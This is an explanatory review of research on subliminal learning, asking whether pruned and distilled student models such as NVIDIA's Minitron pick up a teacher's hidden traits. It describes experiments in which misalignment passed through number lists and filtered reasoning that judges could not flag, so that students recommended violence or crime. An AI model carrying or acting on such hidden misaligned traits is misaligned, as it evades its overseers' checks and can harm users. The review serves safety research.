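# Small language models pruned and distilled from larger ones, and whether they pick up hidden traits

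## Pruning, distillation and the ways a trait can reach a smaller model

Pruning and distillation are two methods for making a small language model out of a large one. Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often combine the two by pruning a large model, which worsens its performance, and then training what is left to imitate the original until it regains most of the lost performance. This is cheaper than training a small model from scratch. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) used this approach to make models of 8 and 4 billion parameters from one of 15 billion, and each needed up to 40 times less training text than a model trained from scratch.

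Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that distillation can pass a behavioural trait from teacher to student, such as naming owls as its favourite animal, even when the training data is unrelated in meaning to the trait, as with lists of numbers. They call this subliminal learning. It appears most reliably when teacher and student start training from identical weights, an assumption also made in the theorem they use to explain it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found weaker transfer between models with different starting weights.

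A pruned student starts with some of the larger model's weights but not all of them. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether that is enough for a trait to pass to it subliminally, so any answer has to rest on theory and the nearest cases. The same trait could also reach the student in two more straightforward ways, and telling the three apart requires some knowledge of how these models work.

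### What pruning removes

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are stored in large matrices. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, one for each hidden channel, and every layer revises the list. Within a layer, several attention heads run in parallel, each with its own weight matrices, and bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately, passing it through a wider row of units, or neurons. Both parts add their results to the list instead of replacing it, and the list stays the same length. A network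 can therefore still run with a few layers missing, though it performs badly.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Structured pruning removes whole layers, heads, neurons or channels, leaving a smaller network of the ordinary kind. Depth pruning removes entire layers, while width pruning keeps the layers and makes them narrower. Unstructured pruning deletes single weights anywhere in the network, and it typically needs special hardware or software before it saves any time (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026, *Bielik-Minitron-7B*). The model that a developer prunes is called the parent.

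Depth pruning removes whole layers and leaves the others at full width, while width pruning keeps every layer but makes each one smaller. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, used both methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each time producing a model with about 4.5 billion parameters. The depth-pruned model kept 16 of the 32 layers and all 4,096 hidden channels. The width-pruned model kept all 32 layers but only 3,072 channels, and 9,216 of the 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward network.

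When Muralidharan and colleagues drop attention heads, they fold part of what they drop into some of the heads they keep, by adding the difference between a kept head and a discarded one to the kept head. The student starts from weights that are partly copies of the parent's and partly mixtures of them, so "a subset of the parent's weights" is also a slight simplification.

### What distillation trains on

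The term distillation comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which applied the method to image and speech classifiers. Distillation has two main versions for language models. Hard-label distillation trains the student on text sampled from the teacher, so the target at each position is the single token the teacher produced. Soft-label distillation trains the student on the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities at each position.

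To compare two sets of probabilities, developers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, the loss at one position is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · ln(p / q),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "At dusk we watched the", the vocabulary has just three tokens, and the teacher is a model with an owl trait:

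| Next token | Teacher's logit | p | Student's logit | q | p · ln(p/q) | q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 1.10 | 0.6 | 1.79 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.3 | −0.081 | +0.1 |
| owl | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.139 | −0.1 |

The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. "Owl" can therefore have a logit of 0 in both models but twice the probability in one of them. The loss here is 0.058. The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits. Hinton and colleagues derive this slope as q − p when the softmax temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, is 1. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its slope, so "rain" goes down, "owl" goes up and "moon" stays where it is.

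With hard labels, if the teacher produces "moon", the student's target is 1 for "moon" and 0 for the others, so the training step lowers the student's probability of "owl". The teacher produces "owl" one time in five, so over many samples the average update equals the soft-label one. But if a developer deletes every text with an owl in it, the average targets become 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the student's probability of "owl" at this position can only fall. Soft labels computed on the same filtered text still give "owl" a target of 0.2.

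Real training averages this loss over every position in a large body of text, and Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Pruning pipelines commonly use the loss for recovery distillation, the training right after pruning that repairs the damage. Sreenivas and colleagues use it there without the usual loss for predicting the actual next token. The formula above is the forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability. Tang and colleagues mostly use the reverse KL, which swaps p and q and so weights each token by the student's probability, on text that the student generates. The teacher does not have to generate any text to provide soft labels.

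### Three routes for a trait

A pruned student can inherit a trait through the weights it copies from its parent. If the parent's tendency to name owls depends on particular heads and neurons, and pruning spares them, the student may have the tendency before its training begins. However, when Muralidharan and colleagues pruned their 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion, much of the parent's behaviour survived but much was broken. The KL loss just after pruning was between 5.07 and 8.35, compared with 12.27 for a model of that size with random weights. This loss is an average over all tokens, so it cannot show whether a single preference would survive. Benchmark scores for finished models cannot show this either. Kinas and colleagues cut an 11-billion-parameter Polish model by a third and recovered about 90% of its performance, but that was after distillation and several rounds of further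 training, and the score does not separate what the student kept from what it relearned.

The trait can also show in the teacher's probabilities for words related to it, as with the 0.2 for "owl" above. Soft labels are useful because the probabilities of tokens that do not appear carry information. Hinton and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits by removing every 3 from the data used to train a student. The student still received the teacher's probability that each 2 or 8 was a 3, and after they adjusted how readily it answered "3" overall, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Soft labels can also leak facts that follow no pattern. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised a set of input–label pairs, and students that saw soft labels for only a fraction of the pairs still learned something about the ones held out.

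For language models, the best evidence comes from Tang and colleagues. They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-160M, on synthetic documents that present one animal as the one people love most, then used it as a teacher to score continuations written by a fresh copy of the base model. A student trained on these scores picked up the preference even though they had screened out text that mentioned the animal. Words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position more than a hundred times as often as among the untuned model's. When they limited the loss to those top ten tokens and removed 43 tokens that name animals, transfer fell sharply. Most of the apparently hidden transfer in this set-up therefore depended on training the student on the high probabilities its teacher gave to words for the animal.

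It did not fall to zero, though. The remaining route by which a trait can reach the student is through data unrelated to the trait, and only this is subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues count a text as semantically related to a trait if it refers to the trait or is associated with it, so "33", France's telephone code, would be related to a fondness for France. They concede that the line is not sharp. With soft labels, it is best to apply the test to the probabilities as well as the text, since the student trains on both. Tang and colleagues use "subliminal" more loosely, for any transfer through text without animal words. By the stricter definition, only the transfer that remained after the 43 deletions might be subliminal, and even that is uncertain because, as they acknowledge, some of the tokens they left in may still have been related to the animal.

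Soft labels can carry subliminal signals as well as open ones. The probabilities of irrelevant tokens can hold a hidden signal in more detail than samples can. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that whole abilities transferred through unrelated data. The ability to count letters passed through sampled tokens alone, but the ability to predict the outputs of a small random neural network passed to a significant degree only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. Recovery distillation supplies these probabilities, usually for billions of tokens, so a pruned student is exposed to open and subliminal signals at once.

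The subliminal route differs from the others because it depends on the two models' internals. A student of any origin can learn from a raised probability for "owl" if it uses the same vocabulary as the teacher. For signals in unrelated data, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect has so far been most consistent when both models derive from the same one. Partial inheritance might therefore make a difference to this route.

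### Why the order of events matters

If the parent already has the owl trait when a developer prunes it, and the same model then serves as the teacher, the trait can reach the student through the copied weights, the probabilities for "owl" and unrelated data. If the large model acquires the trait only after pruning, the copied weights cannot contain it, so the student can pick it up only from the teacher's outputs, openly or subliminally. If the parent had the trait but later training removed it from the teacher, it can reach the student only through the copied weights, and recovery distillation will tend to gradually remove it.

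Developers may prune a model before or after training it further. In an NVIDIA tutorial, the developer fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model, prunes it to 4 billion parameters and uses the unpruned fine-tuned model as the teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues compared the two orders. They had no access to the parent's original training data, so they adapted the large model to their own data with about 100 billion tokens of extra training. They pruned the adapted model in one run, and in the other they pruned the original and adapted the teacher while the student was learning from it. The two runs recovered about equally well, so performance gives developers little reason to prefer either. But the choice matters for a trait picked up during those 100 billion tokens, because only pruning the adapted model could have copied it into the student's starting weights.

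Whether the teacher acquires its trait before or after pruning also affects what counts as evidence. In the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, teacher and student start as the same model, the teacher acquires a trait, and the student then shifts toward the teacher. A student pruned from a teacher that already has the trait starts as a damaged copy of that teacher. If the student prefers owls after distillation, the training may only have repaired a preference that pruning had weakened. I would call that restoration rather than transfer, and a clean test of subliminal learning has to rule it out by giving the teacher its trait after the student has been pruned.

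### Parent and teacher

The literature on pruning often uses "teacher" for the uncut model both as the source of the student's weights and as the source of the outputs it trains on. Kinas and colleagues, for example, write that the student starts with "the surviving weights from the teacher". This does no harm in the many pipelines where one model fills both roles, but where different models fill them, the term doesn't show which is which. According to the PyTorch project, Meta's pruned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models recovered their performance using logits from both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, so at least one of each student's teachers was not the model it was cut from. Later distillation can use a different teacher again. NVIDIA's *Knowledge Distillation with NeMo AutoModel* shows how to train the 1B model on the outputs of its 3B sibling, while a PyTorch tutorial for the same student uses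 the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

A pruned student inherits its weights from the parent and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Subliminal learning is reliable when the student and teacher share an initialization. A pruned student partly meets this condition when its teacher is the parent or a later version of the parent. Llama 3.1 70B is neither for a student pruned from the 8B model. Meta trained the 70B model separately from scratch, so the student shares no inherited weights with it, however many of its probabilities the student has learned to match.

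## The experiments that found hidden transfer between models with the same base

The evidence that subliminal learning depends on a shared initialization comes mostly from experiments in which teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud, Le and colleagues released the first results in July 2025 as *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published the full study in April 2026. They did no pruning. In the main experiments, every student started with all the weights its teacher had started from, so the results show how strong the effect can be when a student inherits all of them.

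### The owl experiment

The teacher and student both started from the same reference model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano. To make a teacher, Cloud and colleagues gave this model a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before any question. The prompt began "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They then asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and collected 30,000 completions. A filter removed completions that broke the required format, which allowed only 16 different characters (digits, white space and basic punctuation). Between 23% and 38% of completions failed, depending on the teacher. The researchers drew 10,000 at random from the rest.

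The student was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt. They used hard-label distillation, fine-tuning the student on the 10,000 examples for ten epochs, or passes through the data, with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then asked it for its favourite animal using 50 wordings of the question, sampled 200 answers to each, and counted how often "owl" came up.

The model named owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the procedure with four other animals and five trees, and all ten students moved toward their teacher's choice. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt showed no comparable shift. Training on numbers from a teacher with a different preference did not make students name the target animal or tree more often, and often made them name it less. The effect therefore depends on the teacher's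 preference, not just on training with numbers. The training did little damage to general ability. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for eagles lost four percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

Part of the student's apparent preference for owls may be a general tendency to produce the word "owl". In the online discussion of *Subliminal Learning* by Cloud, Le and colleagues, a reader who had reproduced the experiment asked the student for its least favourite animal. It answered "owl" about 1% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% before training. "Owl" also became more common when the reader asked for any three-letter word. This tendency is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the students also shifted towards the animal, though less strongly, when Cloud and colleagues had them write stories or pick a letter from a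 multiple-choice list. Tang and colleagues checked for the same problem in Pythia-160M by measuring the probability of the animal's name in places where it would make no sense, such as after a sum. It rose much less there than on questions about preferences.

It is less clear what in the numbers carries the signal, and it does not seem to take the same form in every model. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within and across the teacher's answers, transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues, working with smaller models, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's completions, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order, yet they kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M. In four OLMo models with about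 a billion parameters, they kept only 5% to 36%.

### Misalignment through numbers and reasoning

A favourite animal is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues also tested a trait that would matter to a developer, broad misalignment. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it recommend violence or crime in answer to ordinary questions. They fine-tuned the full-size GPT-4.1 in this way to make a misaligned teacher. They also made two control teachers, neither of which became misaligned. One was fine-tuned on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code with prompts that openly asked for it for educational purposes.

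Each teacher produced number lists as before. The filter now also removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 187 (the California penal code section on murder). The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 10,000 examples from each teacher and gave them eight neutral prompts, such as "hey I feel bored". A second language model rated almost 10% of the answers from the misaligned teacher's student as misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the control students and none for GPT-4.1 itself. The prompts ended with a request for about nine words, one per line, which made them look more like the training data. The researchers found that this strengthened the effect, so the 10% is not an estimate for everyday conversation.

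The researchers found a similar result with chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. They had the same teachers solve grade-school math problems, then discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or that a judge model scored below a strict threshold for alignment. This removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's output. The student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, while the controls again stayed below 1%.

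Reasoning resembles developers' usual training data more than number lists do, but it gives weaker evidence that the transfer is subliminal, because English sentences can hint at a trait in ways that digits can't. The judge could hardly tell the misaligned teacher's solutions from an aligned teacher's. There may have been almost nothing to detect, or the judge may not have been good enough to detect it. The researchers read a sample of the borderline solutions themselves and found no sign of misalignment.

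If the data contained clues that a model could recognise, showing it the data should have some effect even without training. To test this, the researchers put the number lists into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt as examples, up to the entire dataset, and then asked for its favourite animal. The model still named each animal at its usual rate. A model asked to work out the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance.

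Not every trait passes from teacher to student. In the online discussion, one of the researchers said they had failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth. The same researcher said the transfer can extend to related traits, so a student of an owl-loving teacher may also come to like other birds more.

### Different models in the same family

In all of these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same base model. To test whether that mattered, Cloud and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o. They separately paired GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba (anyone can download its weights). Each model transmits preferences for some animals but not others, so they used only animals for which both models in a pair could transmit a preference to copies of themselves.

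Students reliably picked up the preference from a teacher of their own type. The only different models that reliably passed preferences to each other through numbers were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Transmission failed in both directions between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen. It also failed among GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, even though they belong to the same product family. According to an OpenAI developer whose interview the researchers cite, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share an initialization that GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not.

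A reader of the online version proposed a simpler explanation for why traits did not transfer between nano and Qwen. Qwen's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits, while OpenAI's probably has a token for every number up to 999. One of the researchers replied that GPT-4.1, mini and nano use the same tokenizer, yet traits still do not transfer between them. Different tokenizers may weaken transfer, but sharing a tokenizer is not enough to produce it.

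The exception, transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, is the part of this experiment most relevant to pruned models. OpenAI released the two models almost a year apart and trained them differently after their common starting point, so their weights were no longer identical when Cloud and colleagues used them. Transfer between them suggests that a common starting point can be enough for transfer even after further training has changed the models' weights. A pruned student has also changed since its common starting point with its teacher, though by losing weights as well as by further training.

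Evidence from one pair is limited. The claim about initialization rests on an interview, and outsiders cannot inspect either model's weights. The negative results are less firm than the positive ones because the researchers ran each OpenAI pairing only five times, with a different animal each time. They could easily have missed small effects like those that Tang and colleagues later found between different models. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI pruned mini or nano from GPT-4.1, so their failure to learn from it is not evidence against transfer to pruned students.

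### Weaker results in open models

The open-weight models gave less consistent results, even when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on every animal it already named at least 2% of the time. A few, including cat, penguin and phoenix, transferred strongly, but most showed a weak effect or none. Results became more consistent when the researchers put a few numbers before each test question to make it resemble the training data. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the share of answers naming the target animal rose by an average of 31% relative to its starting level, but fell by 8% in students trained on ordinary numbers.

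Part of the explanation may lie in how researchers fine-tune these models. They commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + c · BA

Here c is a fixed scaling factor. The number of columns in B is called the rank, and a low rank limits the kinds of change training can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in Qwen2.5-7B and found that transfer rose and then fell as the rank increased. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50% at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights directly.

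The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student was trained on its numbers under Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. When Nief and colleagues tested the student with an empty system prompt, the wolf rate was 13% instead of 50%. They also found that applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt preserved most of the effect for cats and eagles.

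Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that traits passed subliminally under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. This matters for pruned models because recovery distillation normally trains all the student's weights. If subliminal learning really did depend on LoRA, a pruned student would be unlikely to pick up hidden traits during recovery.

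Tang and colleagues showed that LoRA is not necessary for transfer by obtaining it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain stochastic gradient descent, at a much higher learning rate than the usual optimizer needs. This does not show that transfer is common under full fine-tuning, since Pythia-160M is far smaller than the chat models in which the other two teams found that the effect disappeared. The strongest results, from OpenAI's models, do not help settle the question because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

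Nief and colleagues also found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, even between identical copies. If a trait failed to transfer to a student pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, that would therefore be little evidence that pruning prevented the transfer, unless the same experiment worked with the unpruned model as the student.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared initialization should help hidden traits transfer. In the theorem, a teacher and a student each take one step of gradient descent, the basic procedure for training a neural network. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, is a list of slopes that show how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

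Let θ₀ be the full list of weights from which both models start. The teacher trains on a loss Lₜ, which might reward it for naming owls. Its new weights are

θₜ = θ₀ + ε · Δθₜ, where Δθₜ = −∇Lₜ(θ₀),

and ε is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The student then trains to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which need have nothing to do with owls. Its imitation loss Lₛ can be either squared error or the softmax cross-entropy, which has the same gradient for the student as the KL divergence. Its new weights are

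θₛ = θ₀ + α · Δθₛ, where Δθₛ = −∇Lₛ(θ₀),

and α is the student's own step size. The theorem compares the directions of the two steps by their dot product, Δθₛ · Δθₜ, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the directions partly agree and zero when they are at right angles.

Theorem 1 states that if both models start from θ₀, there are two possibilities. Either Δθₛ · Δθₜ = 0 for every ε, or, for all sufficiently small ε,

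Lₜ(θₛ) < Lₜ(θ₀).

In the second case the student has improved on the loss used to train the teacher, although the student never trained on that loss. If the teacher learned to name owls, the student has become slightly more likely to name them too. The inputs on which the student imitates the teacher affect how much it improves but cannot make it worse on that loss.

A made-up model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's score for owls is a, and its score for a certain number is a + b. Training the teacher to score owls higher raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so a step of gradient descent raises them by the same amount, to 0.05 each if the step is just large enough to close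 the gap. The student's number score now matches the teacher's, and its owl score has risen to 0.05, half the teacher's, without any training on owls, because both scores depend on a.

If the number score had depended on b alone, the teacher's training would not have changed it, and the student would have had nothing to learn. This is the theorem's first possibility, in which the dot product is zero. Cloud and colleagues expect this to happen in practice only if someone designs the losses to cause it.

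### Why the proof needs identical weights

For softmax cross-entropy, the proof begins with the slopes q − p from the earlier owl example, where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's. Before the teacher takes its step, the two models are identical, so q equals p for every token on every input. All the slopes are therefore zero, and training the student to imitate this teacher would not change the student's parameters.

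The teacher then takes its small step, which moves p slightly away from q. Because p and q were equal before, the whole gap comes from the teacher's update, and the student's gradient reflects only that update. If the two models had started from different weights, their outputs would usually have differed already, and that earlier difference would dominate the student's step.

It remains to show that the student moves toward the teacher and not away from it. For a given input, let u be the rate at which a token's logit changes as the weights move in the direction Δθₜ. Each token has its own u. Using a first-order approximation, which is accurate when ε is small, Cloud and colleagues derive an expression that for softmax cross-entropy comes to

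Δθₛ · Δθₜ ≈ ε · average over inputs of [ Σ q·u² − (Σ q·u)² ],

where the sums run over the vocabulary. The quantity in square brackets is the variance of u, with each token weighted by its probability. A variance is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's update shifts the logits of all the possible tokens by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities as they were. So if the teacher's update has any first-order effect on its probabilities for the inputs in question, the dot product is positive.

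Δθₜ points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss Lₜ fastest, so any small move whose dot product with Δθₜ is positive also lowers Lₜ. The student's move meets this condition, so it lowers Lₜ.

The formula allows the variance to be tiny, in which case the student improves by a tiny amount. One participant in the online discussion therefore objected that the theorem is too weak to explain the experiments, since it rules out movement away from the teacher but permits movement almost at right angles to the teacher's direction. One of the researchers agreed that they would not have predicted their findings from the theorem alone. The researcher still thought it informative, because it is not obvious that imitating a model on one kind of input can't push the student away from it on another. Two language models of the time, o3 and Claude Opus 4, both got this wrong when asked.

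### How the experiments depart from the theorem

The theorem covers one small step by each model, but the students in the experiments trained for ten epochs, and a student's weights are no longer θ₀ after its first step. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) call the single step an idealization and argue that part of the alignment survives over many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment in a small digit classifier and found it weak but mostly positive throughout training. Nobody has proved that the alignment must stay positive in a language model.

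The theorem also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs. In the experiments, the student trained on sampled tokens, which only adds noise. The researchers also filtered those tokens, which is a more serious departure because it shifts the average update. Recovery distillation uses soft labels, so it fits this assumption better than the original experiments did.

In the main animal experiments, the teacher's love of owls came from a system prompt. Its weights did not change, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer from teachers that they had fine-tuned to prefer an animal. Blank and colleagues offer a reason why the two kinds of teacher behave alike. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's hidden channels. Removing this vector from the teacher while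 it generated numbers eliminated almost all of the transfer, and adding it to a model with no system prompt made that model's numbers pass on the trait. Adding a fixed vector inside a network has the same effect as changing a bias, which is one kind of weight, so a prompted teacher may not be very different from one that has taken a training step.

The misalignment result goes beyond the theorem in another way. That teacher was trained on insecure code, so Lₜ measures how well a model predicts insecure code. The theorem implies that a student should get slightly better at predicting such code, but not that it will recommend murder to someone who is bored. To do that, the student has to move far enough toward the teacher to also pick up the side effects of the teacher's training.

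### What is proved and what has been observed

The theorem shows that identical starting weights are sufficient for a student to move toward its teacher, given a single small step and complete outputs. It does not show that they are necessary. The belief that subliminal learning requires a shared initialization comes from the model pairings in which transfer failed, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fit it only loosely, since they had a common origin but different weights.

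The effect has appeared well outside the conditions of the proof, with long training, sampled and filtered data, and teachers that differed from their students only by a prompt. It can also occur when the weights differ slightly, but in some cases with identical starting weights, such as most animals in Qwen, there was no noticeable effect. The theorem does not cover a pruned student, because pruning leaves it with fewer weights than its teacher and with outputs that differ from the teacher's even before any trait is involved.

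## NVIDIA's Minitron models

The Minitron models are small language models that NVIDIA made by pruning larger ones and retraining the pruned models on the originals' outputs. Muralidharan and colleagues developed the method on NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B, and Sreenivas and colleagues applied it to two models from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Neither team looked for hidden traits, but they tested how much the inherited weights help the smaller model. They also published the models' dimensions, which can be used to calculate how many weights the smaller model inherits.

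### Scoring the parts of a model

Muralidharan and colleagues first estimate which parts of the parent matter most. They run 1,024 random text samples from the training data through the parent and record how strongly each part activates. They don't compute gradients, because that would take too much memory and computation for a model of this size.

If X is the input to a part of the network, the scores come from these quantities:

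- attention head i: ‖Attnᵢ(X)‖, the length of the head's output vector
- neuron i: X · wᵢ, where wᵢ is the neuron's row in the first feed-forward matrix
- hidden channel i: LN(X)ᵢ, the value in that channel after layer normalization, which brings each token's list of numbers to a standard scale

Each quantity varies across tokens and samples, so the researchers combine the values by averaging their absolute values over the tokens in each sample, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared averages over all samples. If a neuron averages 0.3 on one sample and 0.4 on another, its score over the two is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. When they cut the 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion using nine different rules for combining the values, the loss right after pruning ranged from 7.18 to 10.55. For hidden channels they also add up the scores from all layers, because every layer reads and writes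 the same channels and a channel must be removed from all layers at once.

They score whole layers in two other ways. One is to remove a layer and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The other is a formula called Block Importance:

BI = 1 − average of [ (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) ]

Here x is a token's list of numbers as it enters the layer, and y is the list as it leaves. The fraction is 1 when x and y point in the same direction, so a layer that barely changes the direction scores close to 0 and is among the first removed.

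This scoring could affect which traits a student inherits through its weights. A neuron that responds only to questions about favourite animals would rarely respond to random training text, so it would score low and probably be pruned. A trait spread over many channels might survive better. The steering vector that Blank and colleagues found behind an animal-loving system prompt is spread out in this way, and a student that lost a quarter of its channels could still keep much of such a vector. No one appears to have tested either possibility on a Minitron model.

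### Cutting and retraining

The researchers rank the parts by score and delete the lowest-ranked rows and columns from the weight matrices. They score the model only once. Alternating between scoring and cutting in two or four rounds gave the same loss after retraining, 1.92.

NVIDIA's researchers also had to decide how many layers, heads, neurons and channels to keep. For each target size, they listed every combination of a few standard dimensions that came within 5% of the intended number of parameters. This gave 15 candidate shapes for the 8-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 4-billion one. They retrained every candidate for 400 steps, or about 1.8 billion tokens, before choosing, because the ranking kept changing for about the first 300 steps.

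A model's loss just after pruning is a poor guide to its loss after retraining. When the researchers removed only heads and neurons from the 15-billion-parameter model, its KL loss relative to the parent was 5.07. Removing hidden channels as well raised the loss to 6.33. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, however, the model that had also lost channels was slightly closer to the parent, with a loss of 0.37 compared with 0.42 for the other model.

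The selected architecture then goes through full recovery distillation on the teacher's logits. Muralidharan and colleagues compared several versions of the loss. For a depth-pruned model, the forward KL gave a validation loss of 2.155 and the reverse KL 2.665. In tests on an older model, adding the ordinary loss for predicting the actual next token made the result slightly worse. Accuracy also fell significantly when they kept only the 100 most likely teacher tokens or fewer at each position. The student evidently learns something useful from the thousands of less likely tokens, which could also carry a subliminal signal. Discarding them to block hidden traits would therefore make the student worse.

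For models that lose many layers, the researchers recommend training the student to match some of the teacher's internal states as well as its outputs. A small learned matrix converts between the two models' widths where they differ. The language models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, were trained only on the teacher's outputs. The Minitron models described here did not need the extra matching, and their recovery distillation used only logits.

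### From 15 billion parameters to 8 and 4 billion

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens. Minitron 8B and Minitron 4B each needed about 94 billion tokens of recovery distillation, a little over 1% of that amount and below the 3% that Muralidharan and colleagues give as an upper limit. Their figure of up to 40 times fewer tokens comes from a comparison with Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier model that NVIDIA trained from random weights on 3.8 trillion tokens.

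The saving for the whole model family is smaller, because the 15-billion-parameter model still has to be trained in full. In the project's code repository, *Minitron*, NVIDIA puts it at a factor of 1.8 in computation. That figure leaves out the computation needed to run the teacher during distillation.

| Benchmark | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B | Nemotron-3 8B, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
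| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

Minitron 8B comes close to its parent on most of these tests and beats Nemotron-3 8B on all of them. Nemotron-3 is from an earlier generation, so its older data and design probably explain some of its lower scores.

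The researchers pruned and retrained Nemotron-4 15B to make Minitron 8B, then pruned Minitron 8B to make Minitron 4B. With equal compute, this route gave an MMLU score of 42.5, compared with 37.8 for pruning the 15-billion-parameter model directly to 4 billion. For the final distillation, they used Nemotron-4 15B as the teacher because it worked better than Minitron 8B. Minitron 4B descends from its teacher, but the long period of training between the two prunings meant that its starting weights were no longer copies of the teacher's. It therefore shares less of its initialization with Nemotron-4 15B than Minitron 8B does.

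Muralidharan and colleagues also tested when in the large model's training to prune it. NVIDIA had trained Nemotron-4 mostly on web text, followed by a shorter phase on cleaner data. Pruning the finished model and retraining it on the cleaner data gave an MMLU score of 61.9, compared with 54.7 for pruning the model before its second phase and retraining it on both kinds of data. The researchers suggest that developers could likewise prune a model after alignment training and retrain it on part of the alignment data. The pruned model would then start with weights that already carried the effects of alignment training, including any side effects.

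Minitron 8B was pruned from Nemotron-4 15B, according to both the paper and the code repository. NVIDIA's *Nemotron / Minitron*, a documentation page for its AutoModel software, lists the parent as Llama 3.1 8B. This must be a mistake, since Minitron 8B also has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, twice the size of Llama's. Anyone planning an experiment on these models should check which model is the parent.

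### What the inherited weights contribute

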